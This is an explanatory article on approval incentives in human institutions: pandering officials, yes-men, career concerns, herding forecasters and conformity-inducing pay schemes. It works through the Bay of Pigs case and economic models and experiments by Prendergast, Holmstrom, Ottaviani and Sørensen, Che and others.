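# Pandering, yes-men and approval-seeking agents in human institutions

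## What it means to be rewarded by approval

Many people's living depends on someone else's good opinion. A manager's view of an employee decides her raise, a minister needs the ruler's confidence to keep his job, voters decide whether a politician stays in office, and a newspaper needs readers who like what it prints. People in such positions have a reason to work well, because good work usually pleases, but they also have a reason to please in other ways. An official *panders* when she takes the popular course although her own information favors a different one. A *yes-man* is a subordinate who shifts a report toward what the superior seems to believe already. Economists have formally modeled this behavior since the 1980s, and researchers have looked for it in offices, dictatorships, planned economies, elections and news markets.

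### An adviser and a plan

In early 1961 Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had just joined the White House staff, thought that President Kennedy was about to make a serious mistake. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was training Cuban exiles, eventually about 1,400 of them, to land in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a Harvard teaching case, Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy in February opposing the plan, then kept quiet because pressing the point would only have earned him a "name as a nuisance". On 4 April Kennedy went round a meeting of senior advisers asking for something close to a yes or a no. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody voted no, though several men later claimed to have had serious doubts. This account may overstate the agreement, since General David Gray, whose notes appear in the State Department's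 *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on Cuba, wrote that Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan.

Kennedy did not poll Schlesinger but took him aside afterwards, and Schlesinger told him that he was against the invasion. A week later the president's brother Robert told Schlesinger, "Don't push it any further." The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April, and the invasion collapsed within days.

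Schlesinger did dissent, but mildly. In his February *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, he predicted worldwide protest but also suggested ways to make an attack easier to justify, such as luring Castro into striking first. On 5 April he wrote "I am against it", but some paragraphs later he wrote that the risks of going ahead only slightly outweighed those of calling it off.

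*The Highbrow in American Politics*, Kopel's study of Schlesinger's career, offers both fear of displeasure and awe at the security officials' united front as explanations for Schlesinger's conduct. A newcomer who hears the head of the CIA and the military chiefs back a plan has an honest reason to doubt himself. From the outside, an adviser who softens a warning to protect his standing looks just like one who softens it because he has become less sure. Proving that approval distorts advice requires telling the two apart.

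### Principals, agents and the alternatives to approval

Economists call someone who acts on behalf of another person or group an *agent*, and the person or group the *principal*. The agent usually knows more about the matter. Kennedy was a principal and Schlesinger one of his agents. An *approval incentive* is a reward that depends on the principal's opinion of the agent or of what the agent did. The reward need not be money. Schlesinger, for example, stood to lose access to Kennedy and the chance to be heard.

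A principal can instead pay for a measured result, as a firm does with a salesman on commission. Anyone can count the sales, and the salesman can sue for what the firm owes him. A principal can also give orders. A clerk told to file letters by date has nothing to decide, and her employer only has to check that she complied. But orders make no use of what the agent knows and the principal does not. Under an approval incentive, the agent uses her own judgment, and the principal then judges her by standards he may never have written down.

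*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) distinguishes contracts that a court can enforce, which pay for a measured result, from promises to reward good work when only the boss can judge whether the work was good. Because no court can enforce such a promise, the worker has to trust that the firm wants to keep its reputation as an employer. Many workplaces use both. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment famous for its piece rates, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus that reflected management's opinion of her cooperation, dependability and similar qualities.

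### Why principals rely on opinion

The plainest reason to reward people by approval is that most work leaves no countable result that captures its value. Prendergast (1998), in *What Happens within Firms?*, a survey of the evidence on pay, writes that in most firms a comprehensive objective measure of one worker's performance is "almost impossible" to obtain. Managers set at least part of the pay of 85 percent of full-time employees in the United States, according to earlier research cited by Andrabi and Brown (2022) in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*.

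Firms that pay on partial measures of performance sometimes regret it. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, and they produced steady rises by manipulating shipment dates and paying for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs.

Baker and colleagues, who collected these cases, also give a simple mathematical model of the problem. A worker's effort raises both the chance of producing something worth 1 to the firm and the chance of hitting a measured target. On some days effort helps the firm but not the target, on others a little effort hits the target without helping the firm, and the worker knows which kind of day it is. If V is the variance of this mismatch, the firm's best bonus for hitting the target is 1/(1 + V). With a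 perfect measure, V is zero and the bonus equals the full value of the work. The best bonus falls to half that value at V = 1 and a quarter at V = 3, so a firm with a poor measure does best with weak incentives.

A manager's opinion can make up some of the difference. Since the worker cannot sue for a discretionary bonus, the firm will pay it only while its future dealings are worth more than the money it would save by breaking its word, which limits the bonus's size. Baker and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that bonuses based on opinion become impossible if the measured target is close to perfect, because a firm that broke its promise could fall back on the target with almost no loss, and workers would expect it to do so.

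Andrabi and Brown tested whether opinion does better than measurement in practice, in an 18-month randomized trial with 234 private schools in Pakistan. Some schools gave every teacher a 5 percent raise. Others ranked teachers and gave raises from 0 to 10 percent, based on either the manager's rating or pupils' test results. Both rankings raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But under test-based pay, teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation, and pupils lost some of their love of learning. Managers' ratings did not cause these harms. Their effect depended on the manager, though, and in schools with the worst fifth of managers, Andrabi and Brown could not rule out that ratings had no effect. School heads could also watch teachers at work, which voters and presidents can rarely do with the people they judge.

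The other reason for approval is that people delegate decisions to those who know more. Maskin and Tirole (2004) base their theory of government in *The Politician and the Judge* on this idea. Representatives have more experience and information than the average citizen, and more reason to use them, since a single voter has almost no influence on policy. That is a good argument for letting the agent decide, but it also means that the person giving approval knows less than the person seeking it.

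### What an agent can distort

An agent who wants approval and has the power to decide can change the action itself to win it. This is pandering in the strict sense, and Maskin and Tirole's model centers on it.

Someone who only advises can distort the opinion she states. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traces this to subjective evaluation, which gives a worker a reason to agree with her supervisor. The American military chiefs offer a milder example from 1961. Gray's committee took a somewhat pessimistic view of the CIA plan, but the chiefs thought it improper to criticise another agency's operation unasked, and wrote that it had "a fair chance" of success. Gray later explained that his committee had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy's officials took it as something like an endorsement.

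Rewarding people for approval can distort which tasks they work on, even when nobody says anything false. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, studied Chinese civil servants who each answered to two supervisors, and found that those who knew which one would evaluate them put more effort into that supervisor's assignments. The Pakistani teachers whose raises depended on ratings likewise prioritized administrative chores, which managers probably liked.

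The last kind of distortion is in the *record*, the account of what has already happened. After the first air strike on Cuba, the exile pilots claimed heavy damage, but reconnaissance flights showed only five of Castro's twenty-nine planes definitely out of action. The pilots may well have believed what they said. But a principal who relies on such accounts to judge both the plan and the people loses his means of catching the other distortions. Measured targets also tempt people to falsify records. Salespeople at the credit-report company Dun & Bradstreet were accused of overstating customers' past usage to sell them larger subscriptions.

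### Beliefs and expectations

The formal models use three ideas, which one invented example can illustrate. A boss has to choose between courses A and B. Before he hears any advice, he thinks A has a 0.7 probability of being right. This probability is his *prior belief*, written p, and A is the *popular action*, the one he would choose without advice. His adviser is either an expert, who always knows the right course, or a guesser, who tosses a coin. The boss thinks the two types are equally likely.

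She recommends B. If experts are honest, they recommend B only when it is right, 30 times in 100, while guessers recommend it 50 times in 100. Among 100 experts and 100 guessers, 30 of the 80 recommendations of B come from experts, so the chance that she is one drops from 50 percent to 37.5. Had she recommended A, it would have risen to 70 out of 120, or about 58 percent. The boss is *updating* by Bayes' rule, weighing each possibility by how well it would have predicted what he has just seen. He bears her no grudge and has made no error, yet disagreeing has lowered her standing before anyone knows which course was right.

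Now suppose that she is an expert, knows that B is right and cares only about her standing. She will recommend A. The boss can work this out too, so his expectations have to change. Theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which each side does the best it can given what it expects of the other, and the expectations turn out to be correct. In one equilibrium, the boss expects every expert to recommend A, whatever she knows. Only guessers then recommend B, so an expert who recommended B would be taken for a guesser. Experts therefore recommend A, as the boss expected, and he learns nothing from them about A and B.

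Her incentives change if the boss may find out which course was right before he decides on her future. The probability that he does is the *outcome feedback*, f. If he again takes experts to be honest and B proves right, the chance that she is an expert rises to two in three if she recommended B. It falls to zero if she recommended A, because an honest expert would not have been wrong. In this example she does better by being honest once f is above about 24 percent. If the boss starts out surer of A, with p at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 42 percent. Feedback makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a boss who still expects all experts to agree with him will think that a dissenter who proves right guessed luckily.

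One question to ask in any real case is therefore how strong the principal's prior belief is. Maskin and Tirole suggest that it tends to be weak on technical questions and strong on familiar ones, especially matters of basic values. Another question is whether the outcome becomes known in time to affect the reward. The exiles' defeat came soon enough to change Schlesinger's standing. Kopel reports that Kennedy told his staff how good Schlesinger's memorandum would look in a book about the administration.

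The example leaves out how much the agent stands to lose, because its adviser cares only about her standing. Real agents usually care about the result as well. In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official wants both to hold office and to be remembered for doing great things, and whether she panders depends on which wish is stronger. For the civil servants de Janvry and colleagues studied, one supervisor's assessment could decide whether a two-year contract ended or led to a permanent government post. An adviser with university tenure and a book to write risks much less.

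### Discipline and selection

Approval also does good, in two ways that Maskin and Tirole distinguish in their account of elections. Elections *discipline* officials, since one who would rather do favours for an interest group behaves better if she has to face the voters. They also *select* officials, because voters can remove those whose aims differ from their own. The trial in Pakistan is evidence for discipline, since the prospect of a manager's rating improved teaching. It provides little evidence about selection, because it lasted 18 months and varied only raises.

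The two benefits can conflict. Voters can tell good officials from bad only if the two behave differently, and a strong enough fear of losing office can make them behave alike. Following public opinion also improves some officials' decisions and worsens others'. Suppose the public is right seven times in ten, well-meaning officials always know the right course, and self-serving ones always want the wrong one. If fear of the voters makes every official take the popular course, self-serving officials go from always wrong to right seven times in ten, and well-meaning ones fall from always right to the same rate. On a single decision of this kind, that fear does more good than harm if fewer than seven officials in ten mean well.

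## Career concerns, or working for a reputation

In the cases so far, one principal judges one agent, usually on a single decision. Over a working life, many possible employers form opinions of the same person, and her next wage depends on those opinions. Economists call the incentives this creates *career concerns*. In 1980 Eugene Fama argued that they often remove the need for incentive contracts, because managers who care about their standing in the labor market will behave well anyway. Bengt Holmstrom wrote a model to examine this claim in 1982, which was published in a journal as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999).

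### Effort that fools nobody

A manager in this model receives a wage at the start of each year and no bonus. Her output is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented she is. Employers compete for her, so each year's wage equals the output they expect from her.

Suppose she works for two years. In the second she makes no effort, since no later wage depends on it, so her second wage is the employers' estimate of her talent after the first year. They start from her first-year output, subtract the effort they expected of her, and average what remains with their earlier estimate. The weight on the new evidence is k = h₂/(h₁ + h₂). Here h₁ is the precision of the earlier estimate (the inverse of its variance), and h₂ is the precision of a year's output as a sign of talent, which is lower the more luck matters.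 If she works one unit harder than they expect, her output rises by one and her next wage by k. That is worth βk to her now, where the *discount factor* β is today's value of a payoff of 1 next year. She works up to the point where the marginal cost of effort is βk.

In an invented example, effort a costs her a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient effort is 1. If β is 0.9 and talent is as uncertain as luck, k is 0.5 and she chooses an effort of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

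Employers can do this calculation too. They expect 0.45, subtract it from her output, and on average judge her talent correctly. She would still lose by doing nothing. That would save her effort worth about 0.10, but employers would subtract 0.45 anyway and underrate her talent by 0.225, a loss to her of about 0.20 at today's value. Holmstrom compares her position to a rat race.

The motive weakens as opinion of the manager settles. After nine earlier years of output, a tenth counts for only one eleventh of the estimate, and a manager with one more year to work after this one chooses an effort of about 0.08. Someone with a long career ahead has more to gain, because a good year raises every later wage. With the same numbers and no retirement date, effort starts at about 1.56, well above the efficient level, and falls to about 0.53 by the tenth year. These two figures use a correction from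 Heinsalu (2018), *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*. Holmstrom's printed formula began its sum a year too early and so counted a wage the manager had already received. Young managers still overwork under the corrected formula. Holmstrom thought this pattern matched ordinary experience, and cited a study in which younger employees were more productive than older ones in similar jobs, though he did not find its evidence overwhelming.

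If a manager's talent is fixed, employers eventually learn what it is and effort falls to zero. If talent drifts over the years, employers keep learning and effort settles at a steady level. That level is efficient only if the manager values next year's money as highly as this year's, so Fama's conclusion holds only under rather special conditions. Reputation can also reward effort that produces nothing, as in Holmstrom's example of students working hard for grades in a world where schooling adds nothing to their skills.

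### Avoiding the test

Holmstrom also asked how career concerns affect a manager's choice of investments when her skill lies in picking good projects. Suppose half of all managers are talented, and a certain project succeeds 80 percent of the time under a talented manager and 40 percent of the time under any other. If it succeeds, the chance that its manager is talented rises to two in three, and if it fails, the chance drops to one in four. On average her reputation stays at one half, so the project exposes her to risk with no expected gain.

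A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather not invest. She can report that she found no project worth funding, and her superiors can't prove otherwise. She doesn't care what the firm stands to gain or lose from a project, since her wage depends only on how much the result would reveal about her. She prefers projects whose failure she could blame on something else. Holmstrom found that when superiors also can't check her estimate of a project's chances, even a manager who is indifferent to risk proposes nothing. He suggested that firms may have detailed, centralized investment procedures partly to judge their managers properly.

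He acknowledged that some managers would behave differently. A manager who knows she is better than employers believe has a reason to take risks, because the results will probably prove her right.

### Hiding one's own opinion

Managers who do invest can protect themselves by following others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for a manager worried about her reputation, though it is wasteful for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that able managers receive related information while the others receive unrelated noise. A manager who agrees with her colleagues therefore looks abler, and she shares the blame if the investment fails.

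In a hypothetical example, half of managers are able and always reach the same view as each other, while the rest toss coins. Before anyone sees results, employers would put a second manager's chance of being able at 60 percent if she agrees with the first and 33 percent if she disagrees. She may have good information against the investment, but employers can't see it.

In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that herding nearly always arises even without this link between able people's views. Their later paper on economic forecasters, *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004), gives a simpler reason for caution. The forecaster doesn't know how good she is, and once her audience learns the true figure, it will judge her by how close her private information seems to have been.

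Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 percent, but a forecaster's own research points to 6. If her research is exactly as reliable as the general view, her honest forecast is the average, 4 percent. An audience that assumes she is honest will conclude from this that her research pointed to 6. But she expects growth of about 4 percent, so she expects her research to look wrong. She would prefer the audience to think it had pointed to 4, so she must forecast 3, the average of 2 and 4.

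Audiences may come to expect a forecaster to shift her forecasts, but they can't correct for it the way Holmstrom's employers subtract the effort they expect. She would want to shift any exact forecast they trusted. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she doesn't reveal everything she knows in any equilibrium. In the simplest informative equilibrium, she reveals only whether her information lies above or below the general expectation. Her forecasts then lean neither way, but her wish to look like a good forecaster makes them vague.

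All of this happens even though the audience always learns the truth. The expert adviser in the earlier example always knew the right course, so she could rely on the outcome to prove her right. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster knows her information may be wrong, and she has good reason to think it is when it conflicts with a strong general expectation.

### Looking unbiased

Some advisers worry more about seeming biased than about seeming incompetent. Stephen Morris modeled this in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, an honest adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker can't be sure the adviser is honest, because some advisers always push in one direction.

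Suppose a mayor is deciding whether to build a road. In this invented example, half of the available advisers are biased and always recommend building. The other half are unbiased, recommend what they think is right, and are correct 80 percent of the time. An adviser who says "don't build" must be unbiased, even if she turns out to be wrong, because the biased ones never say it. An adviser who says "build" has a 44 percent chance of being unbiased if she turns out to be right, and 17 percent if she turns out to be wrong. An unbiased adviser who believes in the road therefore damages her credibility by recommending it, even if she is later proved right.

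She might accept that if this were the last decision. But she wants the mayor to believe her next time, so she may argue against a good road today for the sake of better decisions later. In Morris's model, if the later decisions matter enough, advice on the present one conveys no information. The mayor would want her to have the reputation she is protecting, so her behavior is harder to condemn than flattery, and hiring more public-spirited advisers does not remove the problem.

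### Standing out from the crowd

Other models predict the opposite of herding. Suppose the forecaster whose research pointed to 6 percent growth knows how reliable that research is, but her audience does not. If it were three times as reliable as the general view, her honest forecast would be 5 percent instead of 4. Better information justifies a forecast further from the general view, so a forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen find this exaggeration in a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which managers know their own ability and nobody ever learns whether their decisions were right. In Gilat Levy's 2004 model, experts also know their ability and go against the popular belief to look able, even though the truth always comes out.

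According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasters who care about looking accurate are conservative if they don't know their own ability and exaggerate if they know it well enough. This rule is useful but has exceptions. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) lists models in which experts who know their ability still follow the popular belief, and one in which experts who don't know their ability go against that belief.

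The way people compare experts matters too. In a contest that rewards only the closest forecast, such as the one the *Wall Street Journal* ran twice a year, a forecaster gains by moving away from the general expectation, because many rivals will be near it and she would have to share the prize if it proved right. If all the contestants have research as reliable as hers and play this way, she forecasts about 4.5 percent under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula when her honest forecast is 4. She would have said 3 to an audience that took her forecasts at face value.

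Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez study two experts whose audience compares them. If one has a better reputation, she may contradict her own information just to disagree with her rival, because disagreement makes the audience doubt both experts but hurts the rival more. She does this only if the gap between their reputations is large and the audience is unlikely to learn the truth. In their model, experts with equal reputations report honestly whether or not the audience compares them.

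### Forecasters, fund managers and analysts

Herding is hard to detect in real forecasts because honest forecasts look similar. A sensible forecaster with imperfect information stays closer to the usual figure than the economy does, so honest forecasters as a group will miss most booms and slumps. Their errors in a given year will also tend to go in the same direction. Critics often complain about these patterns, but neither shows that forecasters copied one another.

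A better test compares each forecast with its own later error. High forecasts from an honest forecaster are no more likely to prove too high than too low. If her high forecasts usually prove too high, she has been exaggerating, and if they usually prove too low, she has been shading toward the general view. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find exaggeration. Eric Zitzewitz, who refined the test and applied it to stock analysts' earnings forecasts, found strong exaggeration, but Michael Keane and David Runkle found no clear bias after accounting for forecasters making similar mistakes in the same year. The test also passes a forecaster who reveals only "above average" or "below average", although she has kept most of what she knows to herself.

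Other studies compare people at different stages of their careers. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1999 that older mutual fund managers invest more boldly than younger ones, and Owen Lamont found in 2002 that older economic forecasters stray further from the consensus. Both results, as Ottaviani and Sørensen summarize them, fit the view that young people are cautious because they don't yet know how good they are, but not Prendergast and Stole's prediction of impetuous youngsters and jaded old-timers.

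Age is a crude measure of career concerns, however. Older managers are those who have kept their jobs, perhaps because they are better informed, and they have fewer years of wages to lose. Reputation may also matter separately from age. In the model in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), fund managers with good reputations pay for their own research, while those with poor reputations copy others. An older manager might be bold for any of these reasons.

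In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1999) studied whether stock analysts with more at stake in their careers herd more. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, they concluded in the version published in 2000 that older analysts are less accurate because they issue their forecasts earlier. Analysts who publish early have less information and fewer colleagues to copy, so judging by accuracy alone would make the more independent analysts look worse.

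### A laboratory test

In all these studies the researchers had to guess what the forecaster privately knew. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled that information. The 94 participants, at Bocconi University in Milan, were each assigned to be a reporter or an evaluator for all 64 rounds.

In each round, a ball was drawn from one of two equally likely urns. Every ball had an outer shell, which the reporter could see, and a hidden core, and each part was either blue or orange. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell's color gave no information about the core. The reporter told the evaluator which color she had seen. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate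 was higher, so she was paid for seeming well informed.

To keep the game simple, reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, and only those who saw an orange one could lie. In some rounds six of the ten cores in each urn were blue, and in others eight were. With six blue cores, an orange shell means that the core is orange two times in three, so reporting orange can be in the reporter's interest. With eight, the core is still more likely to be blue after an orange shell. A reporter who says orange then expects to look uninformed, so theory predicts that she will say blue instead.

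Reporters chose in advance whether to be truthful. Once they had some experience, they chose the truthful plan more often with six blue cores (49 percent of the time) than with eight (37 percent), as predicted. The amount of lying with six still surprised the experimenters, because honesty paid slightly better there given how evaluators actually behaved. About 41 percent of reporters mostly lied in both conditions, and 30 percent were mostly truthful in both, even where lying paid better. Only 15 percent switched between honesty and lying as theory predicts.

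Evaluators made a mistake that helped honest reporters a little. With eight blue cores, lying was more common, so a report of blue was weaker evidence about the reporter, and a wrong one should have counted less against her. Evaluators instead punished it more. Their average estimate after a wrong report of blue was 30 percent, while someone who knew how reporters behaved would have estimated 44 percent.

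Meloso and colleagues then replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. One program always evaluated reports as if they were honest. Among the 47 new participants who faced it, the truthful plan became the usual choice with six blue cores, and its share rose by 17 percentage points. With eight blue cores, the program made no difference. Another program started with no fixed assumption about reporters' honesty and updated its estimate from their reports and the outcomes. The 48 people who faced it lied about as often as those who had faced human evaluators. Their early reports mixed truth and lies, so the program's estimate of their honesty never rose enough to make honesty clearly worthwhile.

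## Yes-men and the supervisor's opinion

Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters are judged by audiences that eventually learn the truth, but many supervisors never learn it. A manager who asks an analyst how much a new product would sell, and then decides not to make it, can check her answer only against his own impression. Prendergast's 1993 theory of yes-men is about workers in the analyst's position.

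His argument starts with a firm that wants a worker to find something out. Research takes effort that nobody else can see, so the firm makes her pay depend on how good her answer is. The firm doesn't know the right answer, but her supervisor has a rough idea of his own. A careful answer will usually be closer to his idea than a careless one, so the firm pays her more the closer she comes to it. But she usually has some notion of what her supervisor thinks, and she can raise her pay by moving her report toward it.

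The worker conforms because the firm has to give her a reason to work and can only judge her work against the supervisor's opinion, which she can partly see. The argument holds even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery or hire for loyalty.

### Fifteen percent or thirty-five

Suppose a boss wants to know how much sales would grow if his shops opened on Sundays. His worker's research is typically off by 10 percentage points and his own view by 20. Her guess about his view is typically off by 10. With errors measured in units of ten points, the *variance*, or average squared error, is 1 for her research, 4 for his view and 1 for her guess.

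Her research points to growth of 10 percent, and she guesses that the boss expects 40. Her guess is evidence about sales because the boss knows something about his shops, but it is weak evidence because it contains both his error and her error in guessing his view. Its variance is 5, compared with 1 for her research. The best estimate weights each piece of evidence in proportion to one over its variance, so her research gets 5/6 of the weight and her guess gets 1/6. The honest report is therefore 15 percent.

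If her pay depends on how close she comes to the boss's view, she should predict that view instead. Her guess about his view has an error variance of only 1, while her research differs from his view by both her error and his, a variance of 5. The weights therefore swap, with five-sixths now on her guess and one-sixth on her research, and the report that pays best is 35 percent.

The boss may understand all this, but he can't undo it. Holmstrom's employers could subtract the effort they expected from a manager because they could work out exactly how much it was. The boss can subtract his own view from the report, but he doesn't know by how much she misjudged that view. Her research makes up only a sixth of the report, and when he scales that sixth back up, the result includes five times her misjudgment. This leaves him with evidence about sales with a variance of 26, compared with 1.04 from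 an honest report. Combining that evidence with his own view reduces the variance of his estimate only from 4 to about 3.5, while an honest report would have reduced it to about 0.8.

The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this pay scheme may also richly reward the worker for finding out what the boss thinks. That effort is useless to a boss who wants to know about sales. In the example, halving the variance of her research would reduce the average squared gap between her report and the boss's view from 0.83 to 0.82, while halving the variance of her guess at that view would reduce it to 0.45.

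### Weaker pay and fewer decisions below

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers have no reason to be dishonest. Suppose the worker in the example gets a flat salary and does sloppy research, with a variance of 9 instead of 1. She gains nothing by shading her report, so the boss gets evidence with a variance of about 12. That is poor, but better than the 26 he gets from a diligent worker who is trying to match his opinion.

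Economists often explain weak incentives by saying that workers dislike risk. In Prendergast's theory, conformity is costly even if they don't mind it.

He also expects firms to centralize more decisions than they would if workers had no wish to conform. A firm gains less by leaving decisions to workers whose judgments mostly repeat what they think the boss believes.

Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* explains why some subordinates obey their superiors and others defy them. A subordinate may sensibly follow an instruction that contradicts her own evidence, because the instruction is itself evidence. But she may disobey to look able, much as forecasters who know their own ability make exaggerated forecasts.

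### A boss who hides his view

Each step of the argument depends on a condition that a firm can try to change. The easiest to change is the worker's knowledge of the boss's opinion. A boss who states his view before asking for the worker's gets the worst result, because she is then paid most for repeating his view and gains nothing by doing research.

If the worker knows nothing about her boss's particular views, the problem disappears, because her best prediction of his opinion is her best estimate of the truth and she does best by reporting it honestly. The cases between knowing nothing and knowing his views exactly matter most in practice, since workers pick up hints from old decisions and passing remarks. If the variance of her guess about his views were 25 instead of 1, the variance of what the boss recovers would fall from 26 to 2.

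Hanson therefore argues that a boss should hide his opinion until the last possible moment. Setting aside the benefits of teamwork, he should also keep his workers from comparing notes. Yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests that they may be showing dominance, or that they have bosses of their own to impress. A superior who sees a manager disagreeing with all his subordinates may decide that the manager is incompetent, so the manager makes sure they know what to say. The manager also needs to look as if he welcomes independent opinions, and his superior, who may have hired him, may prefer not to check whether he does. Chief executives similarly have to impress investors and customers. Hanson offers no data for this, but it would explain why bosses rarely keep their opinions to themselves, even though doing so is easy.

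### Results that arrive later

A firm that can wait for the truth doesn't need to judge workers against the boss's opinion, but most firms can wait only some of the time. Suppose the worker in the example knows there is an even chance that the true figure will come out before the firm sets her pay. If it does, the firm will judge her against it, and if not, against her boss's opinion. Her best report is then halfway between the honest 15 percent and the 35 percent that would please her boss.

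The boss gains more from this than you would expect from the halfway figure. The variance of what he recovers falls from 26 to 2, because he doesn't have to magnify her misjudgment as much. Even a one in four chance of learning the truth reduces the variance to 5. Occasional checks can therefore provide much of the benefit of constant ones, provided the worker expects them and the firm actually bases her pay on them.

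Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, reach a similar conclusion about employees who use private information to make investment decisions while competing for a promotion. Competition turns them into yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. In the version published in 2013, Nyman and Cummins show that the firm may respond to this danger by removing the contest's incentives altogether, so that employees collect no information, or by raising incentives and research above the efficient level.

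### More workers and more judges

A boss with several workers can compare their reports. Suppose two workers research Sunday opening separately, each with her own guess about the boss's view, and the firm pays them according to how closely their reports agree. This encourages honesty because both are researching the same facts. But both are also guessing the same boss's view, and each knows that the other is probably leaning toward it. With the same numbers as before, both end up giving equal weight to research and guess, so a worker whose research points to 10 and who guesses 40 reports 25. That is much closer than 35 to the honest report of 15, but still well above it.

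They could earn more by agreeing beforehand to report 20 whatever they find, which is presumably why Hanson's boss would keep them apart. Computer scientists call this method *peer prediction*, and have designed payments under which honest people do well by this kind of comparison. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) identifies a weakness in such schemes, which often assume that each person has seen one of two things, such as a good essay or a bad one. Real graders have finer impressions, and schemes that reward honesty in the simple case generally fail to give them the right incentives. For example, a grader who thinks that an essay is only just good enough may do better by misreporting.

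Using more judges can also help. Nyman and Cummins suggested in 2007 that a firm could have a committee evaluate employees, to limit the influence of any one supervisor's prior opinion. If four bosses with independent errors average their views, the variance of the average is 1, compared with 4 for a single boss. If a worker can guess that average as well as she could guess one boss's view, she still shades her report, but the variance of what the committee recovers from it is 5 instead of 26. The gain would shrink if the four read the same briefings and eat lunch together, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

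Adding a second layer of supervision is riskier. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) consider firms that worry about supervisors favoring some workers over others. Checking supervisors' decisions directly creates yes-men, among other problems, so they expect firms to use blunter methods, such as making pay less sensitive to performance and tying wages to jobs.

### Does conformity have a cure?

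Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under what they call an integrity contract, the worker works hard and reports truthfully, and the firm does as well as it would if it could observe everything.

A similar, simple contract is possible in the Sunday example, though theirs may differ. The firm could ask the worker for her research finding and her guess of the boss's view, calculate the 35 percent itself, and pay her according to how close that figure came to the boss's view. Because the firm does the shading for her, she can report 10 and 40 truthfully without losing pay, and the boss can read her finding directly.

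Under this contract, any two answers that also produce 35 would pay her the same, so she would gain nothing by lying or by being honest. She would also have to tell her boss what she thinks he believes, which might offend him, and she could still put effort into guessing his view. Even with these weaknesses, the contract means that Prendergast's trade-off is less a law than a result of the ordinary practice of asking for one opinion and judging it.

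Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the serious problem lies in government, where no market punishes it. Competition probably does punish a boss who encourages agreement out of vanity, but it does less about the conformity in Prendergast's theory, which comes with the best pay scheme available to the firms in his model and would affect their rivals too. Profits also arrive late and seldom reveal which of many reports was wrong.

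### Persuading someone who can refuse

An adviser may distort her advice even if the boss has no hidden opinion to guess and nobody pays her to agree with him. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser and a boss who both want the boss to choose the best project. The two disagree only when the boss would rather keep his money than approve any project, because the adviser gets no benefit unless he approves one.

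In their example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two is worth either 4 or 6, with all combinations equally likely. Only the adviser knows the true values. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the boss. If the adviser always recommends the better project, she recommends project one only when it is worth 7, and the boss accepts. She recommends project two whenever project one is worth 1. Project two is then worth 5 on average, so he refuses. Because she expects him to refuse, she has a reason to change her recommendation.

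Che and colleagues find an equilibrium in which she is honest except when project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4. If doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the boss, she then recommends project one a third of the time. Because she recommends project two less often when it is worth only 4, its average value when recommended rises to exactly 5.2. The boss is then indifferent between project two and doing nothing, and accepts project two a quarter of the time. He always accepts project one. When the values are 1 and 4, she can have 1 for certain or a quarter chance of 4, so she has no reason to prefer either recommendation.

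The adviser leans toward project one, although it is worth 4 on average and project two is worth 5. A project's appeal to the boss depends on what the boss infers when someone who knows both projects ranks it first. A project with a small chance of being great gains more from that ranking than a solid one does. Che and colleagues call the first kind "conditionally better-looking."

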